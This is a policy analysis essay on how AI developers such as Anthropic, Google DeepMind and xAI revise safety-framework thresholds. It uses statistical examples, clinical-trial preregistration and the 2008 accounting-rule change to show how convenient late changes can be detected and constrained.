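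Anthropic gradually accepted competitors' conduct as a reason to loosen its own restrictions, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the company could do so only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Until February 2026, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if others did less. Since then, it has started from weaker protections and will raise them if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

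In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development under two new conditions. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The second is that every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's own are worse. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't commit to one. These conditions make sense if competitors are the problem. They also require Anthropic to judge how far ahead it is and how careful its competitors are, and either judgment can be hard for a company that wants to continue.

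Anthropic faced several of these pressures at once in February 2026. Its automated research tests were saturated, crossing higher thresholds would have been very expensive, and no competitor had promised to stop. Anthropic gave the lack of such promises as its main reason, and it may well have been the most important, but only the saturation and the approaching cost were new.

### The pressure not to find a crossing

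Anthropic's second justification for the rewrite concerned its own judgement. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. According to Gallagher, a declaration could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the new version, called this pressure enormous but rejected the idea that it had led to unreasonable decisions.

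The admission of pressure is credible because it doesn't make Anthropic look good. The reassurance is harder to rely on, and even if it is true, a problem could remain. A neutral assessor might be equally likely to place each of ten borderline models above or below a threshold. A company that places all ten below can defend each decision, but the neutral assessor would place all ten below only about once in a thousand tries. This kind of bias shows up only in the whole series, and outsiders rarely see enough borderline cases to detect it.

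Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, had predicted this outcome in July 2024, arguing that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for them will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety needs their support to stay among the leaders.

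If Karnofsky is right, a company should report crossing a threshold more readily once the consequences are milder. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, reported by Zinner, is consistent with this, since it came nine months after the company dropped the promise to pause. But its models had also become far more capable in those months, and METR had just published its own calculation, so the milder consequences may not explain the announcement. Anthropic had also acted cautiously under the old policy, when it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger. But those safeguards were ready, so accepting the result didn't require a pause.

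Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, which is what it did. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

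They also point out that Anthropic gave up a credible way to signal that it thought the danger was serious. A pause might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic concludes that a risk is unacceptable, then explains why it is going ahead anyway, won't have the same effect. Anthropic may report its findings more honestly when they don't require it to pause, but those findings will also have less influence.

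### Commitments weakened without a stated reason

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Two of the developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their policies during the study. Anthropic explained its rewrite, but xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change.

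In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also committed in February to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations, but in August it wrote only that it "may" do so.

Google DeepMind's changes between February and September 2025 included these:

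- Its threshold for automated AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number.
- It had committed to updating its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Now it may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary.
- It had named three internal councils that could review its decisions, and it replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".
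- It gave itself room to justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models.

The most important change is that Google removed the number from its threshold. Anthropic had to defend an estimate just below two because its threshold was exactly two. Google can't be challenged in the same way over "historical rates", because outsiders can't tell which rate to double or whether doubling is still the standard. With the last change, OpenAI and Google had both added clauses about competitors within six months of each other in 2025. Stelling and colleagues report the worry that such clauses will let standards fall together, but they also note the Frontier Model Forum's point that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage.

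"Without clear justification" describes the companies' documents, not their motives. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company may strengthen what it does internally while simplifying what it publishes, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. They object that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't distinguish learning from backsliding. All twelve companies also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they will tolerate in terms that others can check, which matters because a company that has never stated its tolerance can raise it without changing its published policy.

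Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an example of a change that came with extensive public reasoning. That is fair for the main changes but not for all of them. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks without explaining why in the policy. The company may have concluded that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way. But when a company rewrites a whole policy, it can easily explain the most contentious change and leave smaller ones unexplained.

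### What a late choice does to the odds

A late change can do harm even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a company may release a model only if it lies in fewer than 50 percent of tests, and the model's true rate is 52 percent. Test results scatter around the true rate in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 48 and 56 percent. The limit is half a standard deviation below the true rate, so the model passes by luck 31 percent of the time.

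When a result comes in at 51 or 52, just over the limit of 50, people at the company look for reasons why the test was too harsh and usually find one, though nobody plans to cheat. If they can raise the limit to 53, the model passes 60 percent of the time. The company needs the change only when the result is between 50 and 53, which happens in 29 percent of cases. Otherwise nobody proposes it, because the model has passed anyway or failed by too much. The staff may sincerely believe that they have fixed a slightly unfair limit, but in practice the company has been using a limit of 53 while publishing 50.

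A choice between measures has a similar effect. Say the company runs three independent tests, each with the same error, and accepts a pass on any of them. The model fails all three with a probability of about 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.33, so it passes 67 percent of the time. With both kinds of leeway, it passes 94 percent of the time. xAI's framework allowed this kind of choice, since it didn't specify which of Grok 4 Fast's two scores counted, and only one was below the limit.

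Running three tests is still a good idea if the company decides beforehand how to combine them. Averaging the three results reduces the standard deviation from 4 points to about 2.3, so the model passes only 19 percent of the time. The extra data make the decision much better or much worse, depending on whether the company chose the method before seeing the results.

### Correcting only the unwelcome errors

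Corrections can mislead even when every one is right. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grading software wrongly fails 6 of those and wrongly passes 4 of the other 40. The raw score is 54 + 4 = 58.

The developer is disappointed and has engineers review the 42 failures. They find the 6 unfair ones, and the score rises to 64. All six corrections are sound, and independent experts would confirm them. But the new score is 4 points too high, while the old one was only 2 points too low, so the audit has made the result less accurate. To get the true score of 60, the engineers would have to check the passes as well as the failures.

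On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer that hopes for a low score will instead look for passes the model didn't deserve. If it corrects those 4 and ignores the failures, it reports 54. Two companies could therefore audit the same test honestly and report scores 10 points apart, only because they wanted different answers.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey on Opus 4.6 both had this weakness, though the errors they found were probably real.

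### Questions to ask of a revision

The two calculations suggest some practical questions for anyone trying to judge a change:

- Would the same people have made this change if the result had gone the other way?
- Did anyone know about the flaw before the result came in?
- Did they apply the new rule to old results as well, and publish both sets?
- Does whoever made the change gain from it?
- Did they announce it, with a reason, when they made it?

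The most important question is whether the company would have made the same change if the result had been the opposite, because the answer would show whether the outcome caused the change. It is also the hardest to answer, since nobody can observe what would have happened. The best available evidence is how closely the company examined results it liked. If it checked them as closely as the results it disliked, it would probably have found the flaw either way.

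Rescoring is easier to check, because a company can publish the old and new figures side by side so that readers see how much the change matters and whom it helps. A change that benefits whoever made it isn't necessarily wrong, but the benefit is a reason to demand better evidence on the other points. Outsiders need an announcement to ask the other questions in time, but an announcement doesn't show that a change is right. OpenAI announced that it would stop rating persuasion, and its reasons still didn't justify dropping the highest level.

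*HLE-Verified*, the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, is a strong example of a correction rather than a convenient change. Others had reported the exam's wrong answers the year before, and the Alibaba team also checked questions where models' answers had been marked correct, so a model's score could have fallen. The team published the old scores beside the new ones. Alibaba had something to gain, because its own models take the exam, but the other evidence is strong enough that this conflict of interest hardly matters.

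The case for calling the British police chiefs' decision to lower their face-search threshold again a correction is weak. According to Wilding and Boffey, they lowered it because forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". If the number of leads had held up, nobody would have asked for the old setting back. The police chiefs could also have expected fewer candidates when they raised the threshold a month earlier. The change benefited the forces, the public heard nothing about it for more than a year, and the police chiefs offered no evidence that most of the lost leads were good.

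In September, by contrast, the police chiefs raised the threshold in response to a laboratory's measurement of bias, and the change had a drawback for the forces. They made this well-founded change and the poorly founded one within about a month of each other and announced neither, so outsiders couldn't examine either.

It isn't clear from the public evidence whether Anthropic's July 2026 rewording of its research threshold was a correction or a convenient change. Some of the evidence favours the company. It announced the change the day it took effect, gave a reason, and described the new threshold again in the August risk report. Readers had also found the February wording unclear before the change. People trying to define a doubling of progress might well have raised the question of a flat trend even if the company had been far from the threshold.

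Other questions remain unanswered because Anthropic hasn't published its rates of progress or said when it first calculated them. Anthropic also benefited in August from being able to report that it was below the threshold, though it gave up that advantage in November.

The same update also allowed Anthropic to end a risk report's coverage up to 30 days before publication. The August report used the full allowance, from 15 July to 14 August. According to the changelog, this was meant to allow a thorough report without last-minute additions, which is reasonable for a 186-page document. But when an estimate is just below the threshold and progress is speeding up, a month of progress can determine whether it crosses. The two changes can be read either as convenient for Anthropic or as a company tidying up its procedures before a large report.

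On 2 December, three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, its policy page still listed the July version as current. Anthropic could have reworded the threshold again and had not, which makes the suspicious reading of the July revision somewhat less likely, but it doesn't show what anyone knew in July.

### The case for rules that can bend

Late changes are hard to judge, but the strongest objection to forbidding them is that companies would then write weak rules. Mowshowitz argues that if nobody can ever make a rule more lenient, the rule can never be strict in the first place. A company that knows it can't correct its first guess will set the limit where it expects no trouble instead of starting with a demanding standard.

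Early thresholds are also guesses about systems that don't exist yet. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Its research exercises saturated quickly, which supports this. Williams and Freund likewise think that today's policies won't remain adequate and that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early.

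Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". People rushing to release a model will come up with rationalisations that seem to them like good reasons. He now expects the leading developers to find a way round a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. If he's right, release decisions depend much more on the companies' judgement than on the written thresholds. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly used that judgement well so far. But outsiders can't check a company's judgement the way they can check a number.

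Loosening also affects other companies, because many developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that others will cite version 3.0 to excuse dropping their own commitments, without adopting the risk reports that came with it. A correction that is right for one company can then lower the standard at others, where nobody has checked whether the same reasons apply.

The example with the limit of 50 percent also shows why a near miss is a poor reason for leniency. Suppose half of all models have a true rate of 48 percent, which is acceptable, and half have a true rate of 52 percent, which isn't. About 59 percent of the results between 50 and 53 percent then come from models that are over the limit. A narrow failure is therefore more likely to be real than to be the bad luck people often assume, at least when good and bad models are equally common.

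The other 41 percent are acceptable models that a strict company would delay unnecessarily. Mowshowitz accepts that kind of delay. He would still let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but he thinks the standard should be much higher than it is now, especially when a result is already waiting for a decision. He also thinks a company should sometimes accept a real loss to keep a rule it has come to think is dumb.

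## Institutional rules that make convenient changes harder

A company that comes to think one of its rules is foolish will rarely accept a loss to keep it unless someone else can enforce it. Medical researchers have tried to hold one another to such rules for more than 25 years, and some have measured how well this works.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

A heart drug trial can record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and dozens of other measures, and a researcher who picks among them afterwards will often find one that improved. To prevent this, researchers register a trial on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000. They name the primary outcome there, which is the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked.

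*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
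| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If neither of the two successful trials is among those twelve, researchers free to choose their measure could have reported success in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56 percent, which is almost exactly the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had tested new drugs against stronger alternatives, but about the same share of trials in both periods used a placebo. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so there may have been fewer good drugs to test. Researchers registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. And 18 of the 25 later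 trials had started before the registry opened, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but it's hard to know how much.

Preregistration also doesn't guarantee that researchers follow their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with the plan its researchers had filed before the trial began. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that nobody had flagged as new, an average of more than five per trial.

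Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared the switch, since there are often good reasons to switch. But researchers had declared only 14 percent of the new outcomes. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guideline that the articles broke.

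Not all of these breaches were serious. The *New England Journal* had correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, and most of its articles needed a letter only because of how they reported less important outcomes. Still, the public plans gave a few academics something to compare the articles with, which let them find the discrepancies in one to seven hours per trial.

Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report. A journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so finding an effect doesn't improve the researchers' chances of publication. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) reports that 96 percent of 152 ordinary psychology papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of 71 registered reports. If 44 of every 100 ordinary studies actually came out positive, rejection alone could produce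 the 96 percent figure only if journals published all 44 and just two of the other 56. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

An AI developer could copy this by having an outside reviewer approve the test plan, and the consequence of each possible result, before the tests begin. The approach does not fit AI tests as well as drug trials, partly because AI tests can go out of date quickly. A trial can count deaths the same way for decades, but a hacking test that was hard in January may be useless by June, and the danger it is meant to measure may have changed too. AI developers can also more easily see results before registering their criteria, because they can run a test on a half-trained model in an afternoon. A drug trial takes years and usually hides from its researchers which patients got the drug.

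A developer could keep its tests current by registering criteria separately for each model, shortly before the final tests. To keep early results from influencing the criteria, the developer could publish every earlier run of the same test, or an outside group could keep the tasks until test day. Anthropic did part of this when it registered two warning thresholds for its virus-protocol trial before testing Opus 4.5. It later changed one of them, which outsiders know only because it had written down the original.

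Some plans are too sensitive to publish, such as those for tests on biological weapons. A company can still commit to such a plan by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one word is altered. After the test, the company shows the plan to a reviewer, who recomputes the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The company would have to publish exactly one hash for each model, because otherwise it could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the most convenient one.

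### Rules for changing the rule

Tests and dangers change, so a policy also needs a procedure for revising it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. These disclosures are equivalent to declaring a switched outcome in a clinical trial, and they make many of the comparisons in the preceding sections possible.

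The reasons given for changes vary in quality. The changelog entry for version 2.0 runs to more than a page and explains most of the changes one by one. The entry for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, is two sentences and a link to a separate post. A rule could require a reason for every substantive change, however small. Such a rule would have covered the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from the list in version 3.0.

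Anthropic has one rule aimed directly at convenient changes, and it applies to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's list of public goals for better security and safeguards. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it can't achieve it. The wording is soft, and the company says the goals are not hard commitments. The policy contains no similar promise about capability thresholds, where a convenient change would matter more.

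A published comparison shows outsiders what has changed, and a required delay before the change takes effect would also give them time to object. If Anthropic had needed to wait 60 days before version 2.2 of its policy took effect, the exception for insiders would have applied from 13 July 2025, not 14 May. Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard, hold the model back or admit that it had not met the standard. Public authorities already allow time for objections in some cases. For example, the European Parliament has three months to object to a new computing threshold.

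The delay should apply only to changes that loosen the rules, because a company that discovers a danger needs to tighten its rules the same day. Someone then has to decide which changes count as loosening, and a single change can do both. Google's new hacking threshold, for example, was stricter for some models and looser for others. A cautious solution is to delay any change that would give some conceivable result milder consequences than before, but let its stricter parts take effect at once.

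A company can also get round a 60-day delay by holding the finished model until the delay ends. It loses two months of sales, which discourages revisions that help it a little but perhaps not those that help it a lot. Waiting doesn't help if a model already in testing is judged by the old version of the rule and the new version applies only to models the company hasn't started to test, much as MLPerf applies a new target only from the next round. In the earlier example of a limit on lying, the model's chance of passing would then stay at 31 percent instead of rising to 60 percent.

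This works well for a model with a clear beginning and end, but badly for a threshold such as Anthropic's doubling of progress, which describes a whole company over several generations of models. For that kind of threshold, the old definition would have to stay in force for a fixed period, for instance until the company publishes its next risk report. Companies also update models continuously, so a developer could call next week's version a new model and apply the new rule to it. Counting all versions from the same main training run as one model would prevent most of this.

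Dual scoring, or reporting the result under both the old and the new rule, can be combined with any of these measures. It takes almost no extra work when only the scoring has changed, but a lot when the old test involves dozens of people writing laboratory plans for two days. It is close to meaningless when both rules depend on vague words such as "substantial". In that case, the company can at least state whether it thinks the old wording would have led to a different decision, and an outside reviewer can disagree.

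### Who approves the line at Anthropic

All of these procedures leave the developer in charge of its own threshold. Anthropic divides the power more than most developers do, because its board must approve any change and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Since version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust must also approve the company's choice of external reviewers, and it can demand an external review of any risk report. The trust cannot veto a change to the rules those reviewers work with, although it has some indirect influence because it elects board members.

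The trust has a stronger role when Anthropic argues that a dangerous model is acceptable because competitors' models are dangerous too. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Requiring a second approval is sensible here because a company under pressure will find this argument the most attractive.

The board's and the trust's powers are hard to assess without public examples of their use. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report and thought it should do so next time, at minimum. The trustees may have seen no need, because METR was reviewing the section on automated research anyway. No public case shows the board or the trust refusing a change that the company's officers wanted. They may have blocked some changes in private, or the officers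 may propose only changes they expect to be approved.

Anthropic also commissions an outside firm about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The firm could confirm that the board approved the July 2026 threshold and that the changelog recorded it, but it would not assess whether the change was convenient.

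Employees are another check because they already know when results came in. They can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to bind them to silence about safety concerns. In July 2026, however, Anthropic limited who sees its full risk reports. Until then, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Now at least 200 people do, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited sensitive information and its growing size, which is reasonable for a company worried about theft, but fewer people can now notice when a public report leaves out something important.

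### What outside reviewers can and can't see

An outside reviewer doesn't share in the profit from a release, and some evidence suggests this helps. During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR asked for more evidence and got it, and both organisations revised their documents several times. Anthropic said afterwards that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. METR has also publicly rejected an Anthropic argument while accepting its conclusion, which suggests that METR reviews independently.

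Anthropic's written rules for full external reviews are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. The reviewer receives the report with only the redactions the law requires, has 30 days to comment, and states publicly whether the other redactions in the public version were reasonable. But the reviewer usually receives the report after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. Until it does, reviewers can't stop a decision, although their public comments could embarrass the company.

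When reviewers assess only redactions, a company doesn't have to justify leaving evidence out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Under a better rule, reviewers would list the most important evidence missing from the public version, whatever the reason.

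METR depends on companies for access. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several developers, that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between them, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose. A reader commented that, by the report's own account, companies could leave the process silently at any time. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reviewer that can lose all access by being harsh has a reason to be harsh only in the worst cases.

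Choosing the reviewer also gives a company influence. Suppose five honest evaluators estimate how much AI has accelerated a company's progress. The true figure is 2.1, just over a threshold of 2, and their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 1.87, so a company that could always pick the evaluator with the lowest estimate would usually be rated below the threshold. In practice, the company knows only the evaluators' reputations when it chooses, so the effect would be smaller.

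The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this "evaluator shopping". Assigning evaluators at random would bring the expected estimate back to 2.1. The proposal is part of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for a federal law requiring large developers to engage independent evaluators regularly.

Embedded evaluators might help most when a company revises its thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls for giving outsiders access similar to an employee's, and writes that the company has begun working with some. An evaluator inside the company can see when a result arrives and who reads it. That information is missing for July 2026, when Anthropic reworded its research threshold.

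### Standards boards and the autumn of 2008

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that auditing achieves little while companies write the standards the auditors apply. She offers accounting as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it, so a company can't redefine profit after a bad quarter. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments would define the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the methods.

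Accounting boards have mostly kept companies from rewriting the rules they report under, but governments have sometimes rewritten those rules on companies' behalf. In 2008, listed companies in the European Union and many other countries followed rules set by the International Accounting Standards Board. Its fair-value rules required banks to report assets held for trading at their current market price and count any fall as a loss. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, prices fell sharply and European banks faced having to report very large losses.

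European governments wanted banks to be able to move such assets into categories where their reported values don't follow the market, and the European Commission threatened to change the rule within the EU on its own. On 13 October the board gave in, without its usual public consultation. The Commission adopted the amendment two days later. Banks that moved assets before 1 November could backdate the move to 1 July.

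The backdating let banks choose how to value their assets after they knew how prices had changed. In late October, a bank whose bonds had fallen from €100 million on 1 July to €85 million on 30 September could decide to value them as of July, which removed the €15 million fall from its profit figures. Deutsche Bank moved about €25 billion of assets and avoided roughly €845 million in losses for the quarter. It reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million instead of a loss of about €750 million.

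The board had reasonable grounds for the amendment. Prices in a panic can fall far below what a loan will eventually repay, and American rules already allowed such moves in rare circumstances. But both points had been true in June, when no large bank needed the exception. As one safeguard, the board required banks to disclose what they would have lost under the old treatment. This is dual scoring, and we know Deutsche Bank's figure only because of that disclosure.

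In March 2009 members of Congress threatened at a hearing to legislate if the American board didn't ease its own fair-value guidance, and the board eased it three weeks later. The international board's trustees later changed its constitution to let the board shorten a public consultation in an emergency but not skip it. An AI standards board would probably face such pressure sooner, because governments regard leading AI developers as strategic assets. Its founders should decide, before the first emergency, which steps the board may never skip.

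### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice each deal with changes to a safety framework. Their main provisions, as of December 2026, are these:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act |
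| Duty after a material change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Essentially the same | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
| Who sees the change | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

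All three also require a regular review of the framework, normally once a year. None of them imposes a waiting period before a developer loosens a threshold, keeps the old version in force for a model already in testing, or requires scoring under both versions. Under SB 53, a developer could loosen a threshold, release the model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later.

The American laws make the developer's justification public, and giving a false one is a legal risk because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the maximum penalty is small. Gallagher compares the $1 million limit with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. The European fines are large enough to hurt, and the AI Office sees the whole framework, but European citizens have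 to trust the office to notice a convenient change.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

SB 53 allows a developer to comply by publishing a framework separate from its best-known policy. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary.

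When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it changed its voluntary document. It explained the change at length, although SB 53's rule on material changes to a legal framework apparently didn't require it to. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed that document to be easy to comply with.

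Anthropic gives a different reason for keeping its central policy separate from its legal framework. It uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as human extinction or the breakdown of society, while laws like SB 53 set their own, much lower thresholds, and it doesn't want the central policy to grow with every new statute. That is a good reason to have a second document, but it doesn't explain why the second document should contain weaker commitments. Anthropic could have copied its firmest commitments into the legal framework and kept only the experimental ones voluntary.

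The law rewards this kind of separation. OpenAI's critics could accuse it of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework was so detailed. When a statute punishes companies for breaking their promises but requires them to promise little, each extra promise adds legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by setting a minimum for what frameworks must contain, or by requiring a company's legal framework to include any safety threshold it advertises elsewhere.

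### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds outside checks without a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, a team inside the company that tests those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the findings. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

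Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the end of January. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

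The accord brings in outside auditors but lets the companies write the standards they are audited against. The deadlines create another problem, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards exist. They could use that month to object to a weak draft, but they could also end up helping to write the controls they later assess, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, names as a reason to doubt an auditor's objectivity.

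Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if accreditation were required, but the accord's terms clearly leave this gap. With little extra work, the companies could make the audits useful against convenient changes by asking the auditor to record each threshold on the day they set it and each relevant result on the day it comes in.

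### What the federal bills would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

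The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which combined audits, risk frameworks and incident reports with uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's duty to publish and justify changes would remain in force.

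Today, a company that loosens its own threshold also removes the obstacle to releasing its model. If a regulator ran its own evaluations and had the power to block models, the company could change its threshold and still be refused a release. The regulator would then face the temptation to loosen its own threshold. The British police chiefs and the Commerce Department, in its handling of Nvidia's chips, both loosened thresholds for reasons other than better measurement. A licensing law should therefore require the agency as well as the companies to publish threshold changes and wait before applying them.

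### Strict procedures and cautious promises

Every rule in this section makes it harder to change a threshold, and a company can respond by promising less in the first place. Anthropic's compliance document suggests that this worry is realistic. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 isn't prescriptive, because the technology moves too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

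The size of the effect depends on what the rule forbids. Suppose Alder is considering a demanding threshold and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will turn out far too strict and needlessly delay each of the next ten models. If Alder may never loosen it, the expected number of needless delays is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If Alder may loosen it for later models but not for the one awaiting a decision, the expected number is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The second rule reduces needless delays tenfold and still prevents Alder from loosening the threshold to pass a model whose result it has just seen. The need for flexibility is therefore a strong objection to permanent thresholds but a fairly weak one to rules that only delay the change until the next model.

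Procedures for changing the text also encourage companies to reinterpret it instead. If an amendment takes 60 days and needs the board's approval, while a new interpretation needs only a footnote in a system card, companies will choose the footnote. The procedure therefore has to treat any interpretation that exempts a model from a requirement as an amendment, with the same notice and delay.

The hardest way around a threshold to prevent is declaring it uncrossed, because the company changes nothing. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the research threshold, it also avoids the guaranteed external review that might have corrected the mistake. The trust can still order a review, but it would be safer to require one automatically, for example whenever the central estimate is within 20 percent of the threshold. In August, Anthropic's estimate of just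 under two would have triggered a review under that rule.
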